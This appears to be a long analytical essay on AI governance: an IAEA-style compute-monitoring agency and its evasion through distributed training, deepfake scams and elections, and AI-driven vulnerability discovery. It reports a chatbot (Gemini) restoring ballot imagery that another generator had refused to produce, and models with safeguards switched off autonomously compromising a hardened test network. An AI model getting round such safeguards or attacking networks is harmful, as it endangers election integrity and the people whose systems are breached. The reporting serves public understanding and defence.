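Iran had enough uranium for about ten bombs if it was enriched further. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026 (Sputnik, *IAEA Chief Calls for Agency's Involvement in US-Iran Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

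The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said on 14 September that he had been forced to pull his inspectors out of Iran. According to Anadolu's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*, they had done no verification on the ground there for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power station in June. He still called the treaty the cornerstone of the system. The Korea Times' *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026) reported that in June he had offered to verify any deal between Washington and Tehran.

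Iran is a useful case for anyone who wants an IAEA for AI. Inspectors did their job by measuring the country's uranium to a fraction of a kilogram and reporting the breach. They had no power to stop the enrichment, and after the bombing outsiders knew less about the stockpile than before. A similar agency for AI could tell governments what was happening, but it would be up to the governments to act.

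### Uranium, model weights and chips

Nuclear safeguards work because nobody can copy plutonium. If a state secretly gives away 8 kg, its stock falls 8 kg short of the inspector's records. An AI model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Anyone who copies the file still has the original, so an inspector has no shortfall to find. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so those models have no secret to protect.

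GZERO Media makes the same point about copying but adds that the most powerful models still need sophisticated hardware. That hardware is the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town and that satellites can spot. The supply chain is in some ways narrower than uranium's. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them.

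It is even possible to work out a rough significant quantity. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training. So:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days

That is about 2,900 chips running for 100 days. A data centre of that size is hard to hide from a determined inspector.

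The number of chips needed falls over time. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, six halvings in four years would cut 2,900 chips to about 45, which would fit in a small office. The plutonium threshold, by contrast, has been 8 kg since the 1970s. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and would end up inspecting universities and ordinary businesses. Counting chips could therefore usefully delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few years, but it couldn't keep the ability rare for decades.

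An inspector also needs to know what the chips are doing, since the same cluster can forecast the weather or train a model to break into banks. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are training. The developer would hand over a log of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small pieces of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. They would also track chip sales, so that nobody could build up an undeclared stock. The plan resembles the IAEA's accounting, but it counts chip-hours instead of kilograms and needs changes to chips or their software that manufacturers haven't made.

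### Proposals for an AI agency, and objections to them

Three founders of OpenAI suggested an IAEA for AI before Gates did. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably need one, with the power to inspect systems and require audits above some threshold of capability or computing. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. Less than a year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that the search for a single institution had faded, because the problems had too many sides and the actors were too varied.

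In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, published a stricter version of the idea as a draft agreement between governments. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. A threshold that low allows for the shrinking numbers above, but enforcing it would require intrusive inspections.

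Grossi opposes a global regulator for AI. He told RIA Novosti (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026) that he was no great supporter of AI governance, because what happens in Russia, China and the United States is too complex to lump together and pretend to manage. He would rather agree on some common criteria and work with the leading companies to get certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. This is a good argument against an agency for AI as a whole, but a weaker one against an agency that only counts large clusters. The IAEA's own safeguards are similarly narrow and concentrate on a few materials.

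Others object that AI spreads too easily. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks this makes an AI equivalent of the IAEA unlikely. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said in an interview summarized by Fortune (2023) that nuclear treaties are a fair model for AI rules, but that rivals can develop AI in secret much more easily than nuclear weapons. Both are right about copying and smaller models, but they overstate the difficulty for the largest training runs, which still need huge buildings and chips from a handful of suppliers.

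Politics may be the bigger obstacle. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told PBS that the United States and China would "absolutely" hold talks as serious, technical and sustained as those of the Cold War. In September 2026 NBC asked Gates whether the US–Soviet agreements were a model for Washington and Beijing. He said yes, but that agreeing on AI would be even harder, according to Ilyukhin's *Договориться об ИИ сложнее, чем о ядерном оружии, заявил Билл Гейтс* (2026). That month President Trump had several top AI executives sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation.

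At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. This resembles the bargain of 1968, in which countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons got help with reactors. Any AI treaty that reserves the strongest models for two countries will probably need a similar bargain.

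### Aviation and the ozone layer

Gates's 2026 version of the agency adds two models to nuclear inspections, and each supplies something that inspections lack. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization writes common safety standards, national regulators enforce them, and the organisation audits the regulators. Microsoft's *Global governance* (2024) concludes from aviation and finance that AI needs three connected layers: industry standards, national law and international governance. If a country supervises its airlines badly, they can lose access to foreign airports, so governments have a commercial reason to comply. An AI agency could likewise certify countries instead of companies, and its members could refuse AI products from countries that fail. Aviation is also the best model for learning from accidents, because investigators publish their findings and leave blame to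 the courts.

Governments can agree on a treaty quickly, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985, and by September 1987 governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, which cut production of the chemicals responsible. The treaty restricts trade in those chemicals with countries that stay out, and a fund pays poorer members to switch to alternatives. Members can tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, without new ratifications. AI rules need a similar way to update limits because a threshold in chips goes out of date quickly. The comparison is limited because the few companies that made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals could sell substitutes, while AI companies have no substitute for powerful AI to sell.

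In *Guest essay*, the abridged reprint of his August text, Gates wants the countries that host the leading developers and "control critical parts of the supply chain" to begin meeting now, before competition makes it harder. This is the most practical part of his proposal, and it would bring in Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as the United States and China.

An agency could also be too strict, and civil nuclear power is the usual example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators added many new requirements, and they approved no new reactor construction from 1978 until 2012. Critics say this left the country burning more coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mostly through air pollution. Gates founded a reactor company, TerraPower, so he has an interest in this debate. The rules weren't the only cause, since orders for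 new reactors had already dried up before the accident. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs such as engineering and supervision caused most of the rise in building costs between 1976 and 1987, though safety rules contributed to those too. The critics are still probably right that the rules were too strict. Excessive caution about AI would slow work such as medical research, and that harm would be as hard to see as the deaths from coal pollution.

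### The four questions

The harm from nuclear weapons was obvious at once. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Since then, people have had to count warheads and the material for making them instead. Nobody can measure whether a policy makes all-out war less likely the way they can use road deaths to judge a seat belt law.

People survived the regime's failures and corrected some of them. In 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries responded by agreeing on common export controls. Iraq's secret programme led to the Additional Protocol. Another country getting the bomb is dangerous but leaves time to respond, which a full nuclear war or an AI disaster on that scale would not.

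The treaty took effect twenty-five years after the first bomb, and safeguards covering all of a country's nuclear material came only in the 1970s. The delay did less damage than it might have, because enriching uranium is so difficult that only five countries had tested a weapon when the treaty took effect. There isn't that much time to make rules for AI, because an open-weight model can reach every country on the day of its release. Four years after ChatGPT, no treaty provides for inspecting AI developers.

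Finally, the people the rules were meant to stop adapted. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment work, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, partly through companies in countries with weak export controls. AI developers who wanted to avoid inspectors would have an easier time, since they could split a training run across many small sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on computers spread over three continents and connected by the ordinary internet. The model was far smaller than the leading ones, but an inspector looking for a single large building would have missed the training run.

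## Email scams, deepfakes and elections

Gates's optimism about deepfakes rests on two claims: that people will learn to distrust them, as they did "Nigerian prince" emails, and that AI detectors will help. Neither has held up well so far. People have become suspicious of AI content but are not much good at recognising it, and detectors that did well on older tests do little better than guessing on videos from newer generators. Deepfakes have nevertheless harmed elections less than Gates feared, though learning and detectors contributed little to this.

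### How the Nigerian prince lost his audience

Gates is right that the Nigerian prince email scam has faded. Advance-fee fraud, the broader category of scams that ask for a payment now in return for a fortune later, made up well under 1% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2024, at about $100 million. But public learning is only part of the reason, because email providers now stop most such messages before anyone reads them. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam and phishing.

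In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that email scammers posing as princes kept saying they were from Nigeria, even though everyone had heard of the trick, because they wanted most people to see through it. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. A scammer therefore wants replies only from people gullible enough to pay in the end, and an absurd story drives away the rest. In 2023 the security experts Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan noted that AI removes the limit on how many replies a scammer can handle, because a chatbot can carry on thousands of conversations at once. Scammers who use chatbots have no reason to drive people away with an absurd story.

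Fraud overall has grown. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 2,000 complaints a month in its early days and has averaged more than 2,000 a day in recent years, according to the FBI's report for 2024. In 2025, the latest year reported, it received 1,008,597 complaints, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Losses rose 26% that year to almost $20.9 billion, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*.

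| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Losses per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 847,376 | $6.9 billion | $8,100 |
| 2022 | 800,944 | $10.3 billion | $12,900 |
| 2023 | 880,418 | $12.5 billion | $14,200 |
| 2024 | 859,532 | $16.6 billion | $19,400 |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

Losses tripled in four years while complaints rose by about a fifth, so most of the growth came from bigger thefts. Most people who complain have lost nothing. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) reports that only about 256,000 complaints in 2024 involved a loss. It gives the average victim's loss as $19,372, but that is the total divided by all complaints. Among people who did lose money, the average was about $65,000.

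Rising totals don't show that people have become less wary. The total depends on how many people scammers reach, what share of them fall for it, how much each one loses and how many report it. Wariness mainly affects the share who fall for it. A million complaints is about one for every 340 Americans, and even if ten times as many victims didn't report, Gates could still be right that most people look twice. If so, their caution didn't keep losses from rising by two-thirds between 2023, when he wrote, and 2025.

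Scammers moved on to stories that careful people believe. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists the costliest crimes of 2025 as fake investments ($8.6 billion) and business email compromise ($3 billion), in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues, stopped suspecting a scam, and transferred about $25 million. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake.

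The FBI's 2025 report is its first with a section on AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses in the FBI report. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that older adults lost $352 million of that $893 million, and that the scams include cloned voices in "family in distress" calls, much like the fake kidnapping in Gates's essay. SecureWorld treats the $893 million as a minimum, which is reasonable because the victim of a convincing fake may never find out that the scammer used AI.

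### How well people recognise AI voices, faces and video

In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked 315 people to sort real faces from AI-generated ones. The participants were right 48.2% of the time, slightly below chance. A separate group of 219 people got a short lesson on the usual flaws in generated faces, plus feedback after every answer, and reached 59%. This is close to a direct test of Gates's hope that people can build the "muscle" for spotting deepfakes. The training helped, but the trained group still misjudged about four in ten faces, and newer generators have fixed many of the flaws they learned to look for.

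Fake voices seemed a little easier to detect at first. In a 2023 study, Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, who caught the fakes 73% of the time. Hearing examples beforehand barely helped. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid tested newer voice clones in a 2025 study. Listeners recognised a voice as AI about 60% of the time, and mistook a clone for the person it imitated about 80% of the time. A parent who gets the kidnapping call has to make the same judgement while frightened.

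In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 973 American adults each judge whether 18 silent video clips of everyday scenes were real or AI-generated. Half were real, and half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. People got 62.5% right, where guessing would give 50%. On average they predicted their own scores accurately, but they overrated their rank among other people by about 13 percentile points. Those whose confidence exceeded their accuracy were also more willing to share the clips. People who used AI tools more, or rated their own AI knowledge higher, tended to be more overconfident. These are correlations, but they don't suggest that familiarity makes people careful. The participants also knew that some clips were fake, unlike someone scrolling through a feed.

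Footage of wars and disasters gave similar results. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, asked 20 reviewers to label clips as real, generated or uncertain. The reviewers labelled 60.3% of the fakes as generated. The rate was 75.8% for the generator whose clips were easiest to spot and 40.7% for Seedance 2.0, a commercial model. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found that people's overall accuracy at detecting deepfakes was 55.5%.

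Training people to recognize email scams, Gates's own example, has also had disappointing results. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 hospital employees over eight months. In 2025 they reported that training had lowered the failure rate by only 1.7%.

Americans already follow Gates's advice not to accept everything at face value. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a March 2026 Marist poll in which 85% expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. More than half told Pew in September 2025 that they weren't confident they could detect AI content, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026). Suspicion was enough to protect people from the Nigerian prince scam because the offer itself was implausible. A message in a daughter's voice can be plausible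 in every respect, so a wary listener needs some way to check it.

### Detectors and labels

A deepfake detector is usually an AI model too. Its developers train it on many clips labelled real or fake, adjusting it until it scores the fakes as more suspicious. It learns to detect differences between the two sets, such as faint repeating patterns that a generator leaves in an image or small inconsistencies between frames. Intel's FakeCatcher, which Gates cited, measures the slight changes in skin colour that come with each heartbeat. Intel claimed 96% accuracy. When BBC journalists tried it in July 2023, the month of Gates's essay, it caught most of the fakes but also flagged several genuine videos as fake.

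Deepfake detectors lose accuracy on new generators because they have learned the traces of old ones. Developers can also train a new generator against a detector until the detector fails. Compression makes detection harder because video formats save space by discarding fine detail that viewers won't miss, and that detail contains much of the evidence. An app may compress a clip again each time someone re-shares it.

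Liang and colleagues made 16,056 fake clips with nine video generators, starting each one from the first frame of a real video, and tested detectors on these clips and the 1,830 originals. Each detector's score was how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. Seven detectors that had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier tests averaged between 43.9% and 57.3% on the new clips, depending on the generator.

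The test was deliberately hard because it included fakes made from real photographs, which keep the real scenery. Detectors built on large AI models and specially trained for the job caught 70.5% of one generator's fakes when the generator worked from text alone, and 42.7% when it started from a real frame. The lower figure is more useful because people who fabricate crisis footage can easily start from a real photograph. When Liang and colleagues simulated re-sharing on social media, these detectors went from catching 46.0% of fakes to 1.4%.

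Even a far better detector would struggle on a busy platform. Suppose a site screens 100,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, and accepts a false alarm on 5% of real clips:

- Real clips wrongly flagged: 99,900 × 0.05 ≈ 4,995
- Fakes caught by a detector that finds 95% of them: 95

Fewer than 2% of the flagged clips would be fake. At the same false-alarm rate, the seven detectors on average caught at most 7.5% of the fakes from any one generator, which here would be seven or eight clips.

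Most voters don't have a specialist deepfake detector and might ask a chatbot whether something is fake. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, tested six popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most of them couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made them themselves. They did better with text, and all six refused to endorse false claims about rigged machines and mass voter fraud. Safeguards against making fakes were uneven. When the testers asked Runway, a video and image generator, for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The testers then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back.

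Provenance labels let people check where a file came from instead of guessing. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of the file's origin and any edits, and anyone can check the signature. A forger can't produce a valid signature without the signer's key, however realistic the picture. Companies can also have their AI generators add a watermark, a pattern too faint to see, to everything they produce. Both methods depend on cooperation. Many apps strip the record from uploaded files, a screenshot loses it, and someone running an open-weight generator at home can switch the watermark off. While most genuine footage has no label, a missing label doesn't prove that a video is fake.

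California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires companies to provide provenance data for the images they generate and to offer free detection tools. When the Brennan Center repeated its test afterwards, the chatbots still failed to spot AI images. By October, according to Ahmed, Gemini's images no longer carried the visible watermark they had in the spring.

Labeling real footage may do more good than labeling fakes, because it doesn't require the cooperation of the people making the fakes. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told The American Prospect (2026) that campaigns should watermark their own press releases, images and videos so that voters can tell which ones are real.

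### Fake candidates from 2023 to 2026

Slovakia came closest to Gates's scenario of a fake on election morning. Two days before its election in September 2023, during a legal ban on campaigning, a fake recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost by about five points. Researchers still disagree about whether the recording mattered, because he faced a strong opponent. In January 2024 a political consultant paid for robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, which Biden won easily.

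The rest of 2024 was calmer than many people had predicted. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world that year. They found that half weren't meant to deceive, and that cheap editing could have produced much the same effect as most of the others. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told PolitiFact that no "massive eleventh hour campaign" had misled American voters about polling places and affected turnout. The AI claims that spread furthest supported stories people already believed. Paul Barrett of New York University told PolitiFact that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters". This evidence supports Gates on deepfakes, but it also suggests that societies hadn't managed older kinds of lies well.

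The 2026 midterms brought far more AI content. In its first tally, the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, found that at least $19.7 million had been spent by late May on ads made or enhanced with AI (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By 11 October it had found 220 such videos, with more than $137 million spent on them, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). The final figure, from the journalism institute Poynter, was $187 million, and Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). That was under 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion in political advertising that the ad-tracking firm AdImpact had forecast for the cycle.

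More than 70% of the 220 videos didn't disclose that they used AI, and the true share is probably higher. The researchers find ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026), so they are more likely to miss ads without one. The count also includes harmless uses, such as a generated handshake in place of stock footage.

Disclosure labels don't always help much either. One ad in the Texas Senate race showed a lifelike fake of the Democrat, James Talarico, with a small label in the corner. Farid, who worked on the face and voice studies, told KEYT that he missed the label when he first watched the ad. Another ad, from the campaign of the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, showed a fake Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon. An outside group ran six more, and PolitiFact quotes one in which Talarico seems to call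 Jesus "a radical feminist".

Talarico won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concludes from the results that the ads failed. That may be right, but one victory can't show how many votes he lost because of the ads, and Republicans did badly across the ballot. The ads were also easier to resist than the hoax Gates imagines, because they came out over several months, mostly from sponsors with an obvious motive, and their targets had time to reply. No one is known to have released a convincing fake on the morning of a very close American election. In such an election, a hoax would not need to fool many people. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

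### When real evidence looks fake

Suspicion also does harm, because people apply it to genuine footage. Liang and colleagues' reviewers labelled 22.8% of the real crisis clips as generated. A politician caught on camera can exploit this by claiming the footage is fake, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend" in 2019. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated. Thousands of people had attended, and other photographs and videos showed the same crowd.

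The best experimental evidence on the liar's dividend is moderately reassuring. In a 2025 paper, Daniel Schiff, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Natália Bueno reported five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. When a politician falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation, support for the politician rose among people who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had seen it on video. However, they collected the data between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could generate a convincing video from a sentence of text. If people stop trusting video, false denials may start to work against video evidence too.

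Some politicians now record every event they attend to have proof of what they said, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that AI is adding to an existing loss of faith in the institutions people rely on to tell them what is true. Gates's remedy could make this worse. Teaching people to doubt videos protects them from fakes, but unless they can also check which videos are real, guilty politicians can claim that real ones are fake.

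### Rules, and opponents who adapt

Fraud produces complaints and dollar losses, so governments can see roughly where it is growing. For elections, researchers can count the ads but not the votes they changed, so a labelling law would be very hard to evaluate. Election harm is also harder to correct. Some fraud victims never recover their savings, but banks and police learn from each case, while a country can usually correct a bad election only at the next one. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court took the drastic step of annulling the first round of a presidential election over suspected manipulation, much of it on TikTok. Voters didn't choose a president until May 2025.

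Old laws sometimes work quickly, as Gates said they could. Less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on robocalls covered AI voices, and it later fined the consultant $6 million. Political ads have been harder to regulate. More than 30 states had passed some law on AI-generated media in political ads by June 2026, but no federal rule requires a disclaimer. In July, Oregon was still investigating a test case for its two-year-old disclosure law, according to OPB (2026). In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one on free-speech grounds. Spending on AI ads grew more than 3,000-fold between one election and the next.

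Deepfakes differ from cars most clearly because an opponent is trying to defeat the safeguards. Gates expected a cycle of detection and evasion, but he didn't say why the defenders should keep up. Someone making a fake can test it against a public detector before releasing it, while the detector's developers have to wait for new fakes to appear. The better defences work even if nobody notices anything wrong with the recording. In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word that a relative in trouble could give over the phone, and a company can require its staff to call back on a known number before sending money. The caller in Gates's example gives the parent ten minutes and forbids a call to the police, because a phone call to the real child would expose even a perfect voice clone.

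## Software flaws, cyberattacks and bioweapons

Security teams have spent nearly forty years fighting opponents who study their defences and adapt, and the internet still works. Patches have kept the damage tolerable, which is why Gates thought that defenders with the best tools could cope with AI-assisted hacking. Evidence from 2026 partly supports this. AI has made flaws much faster to find, for defenders as well as attackers, but people still do most of the work of fixing them. The precedent is much less useful for biological weapons, because people can't be made immune to a pathogen overnight.

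"Tolerable" is a fair word for the history. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment, spread to an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Within weeks the Pentagon funded the first emergency response team for computer security. Later attacks did much more damage. WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in May 2017 and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. A month later NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide, cost about $10 billion by the White House's estimate. Most victims of the two attacks recovered. Both attacks relied on a flaw that Microsoft had patched in March 2017.

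### From a flaw to an installed patch

Fixing a flaw takes four steps, and attackers can gain time at each of them.

1. Someone finds the flaw. If an attacker gets there first, nobody is working on a fix. This is a zero-day, so called because the software's makers have had no days to prepare.
2. The finder reports it. A researcher usually tells the software's maintainers in private and sets a deadline, traditionally 90 days, for publishing the details. Attackers gain if they discover the same flaw in the meantime.
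3. The maintainers release a patch. Around the same time the flaw usually gets a public identifier, called a CVE number. The release also tips off attackers, who can see what changed.
4. Users install the patch. Until they do, their machines have a flaw that everyone knows about.

Most known attacks come after the flaw is public. In the first half of 2026 VulnCheck, a security firm, added 495 flaws to its list of those that attackers have exploited. For 23% of them, the evidence of an attack dated from the day of publication or earlier (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). The median gap between publication and known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, found in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If the two figures are comparable, the typical attack now begins before the typical patch is in place. America's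 cybersecurity agency, CISA, has told federal bodies to fix the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

AI seems to help attackers most after a patch is released but before everyone has installed it. Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they attribute the rise to quick attacks on known flaws rather than to more zero-days. They suspect that criminals find it easier to have AI analyse a patch than to search for new flaws.

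Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also shortening its 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the old deadline was based on two assumptions that no longer hold: that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. Anthropic concedes that the change may put more pressure on maintainers, and it will agree separate timetables for software that nobody can repair that fast, such as some critical infrastructure software.

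### The flaws AI found in 2026

By 13 November VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026. Another service, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. Some of the growth is because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks these figures.

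Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). This is less alarming for customers than it sounds because Microsoft bundles its fixes, so one update can close hundreds of flaws.

VulnCheck says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held at about 1.4%, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Because the total number of flaws is growing fast, a steady share still means more exploited flaws. If 1.4% holds for the whole year so far, attackers had exploited about 1,400 by mid-November, nearly three times the total at the end of June. But attackers had not sped up in step with the search for flaws. They exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025. Garrity warns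 that evidence of an attack often surfaces months later, and that it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up. Of the 1,061 flaws he examined that people had found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, so these flaws seem about as dangerous as any others.

The best public record of how finding compares with fixing comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give defenders early access to Mythos, a model that is especially good at this work. By 2 November Anthropic's models had turned up 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the ones it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 entries marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's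 Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the number reported but not yet fixed as 4,866. So:

217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4.3%

That share is probably too low. Anthropic (2026) puts the total for the same date at 629 flaws patched by maintainers, out of 5,087 reported. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, includes an earlier snapshot of the same dashboard, which makes it possible to see a trend.

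| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled and the backlog tripled. Over those five months Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers fixed about three.

Not every report in the backlog describes a real flaw. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without that check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer tool built into a huge number of devices, received 45 reports. He has analysed 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Sorting them himself took time he could have spent on real flaws. The ledger also understates the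 benefits, because Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

### Whether AI favours defenders

Gates hoped that defenders would find flaws first, and some have. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Claude model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the serious flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Every flaw that a defender removes is gone for good in the updated version, while an attacker has to keep finding new ones. Garrity expects that giving defenders better models will help them more than it helps attackers, and he thinks people have exaggerated the danger so far.

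The attackers are improving as well. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

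That assessment may soon be out of date. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. It had tested the two OpenAI models on a simulated company network that was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both compromised the network without help in every run they completed, and did original security research to do so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and before April no model had compromised even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

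The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A company with alert staff would be a harder target, though many companies have nobody watching overnight. The low price also helps defenders, since a company could cheaply test its own network.

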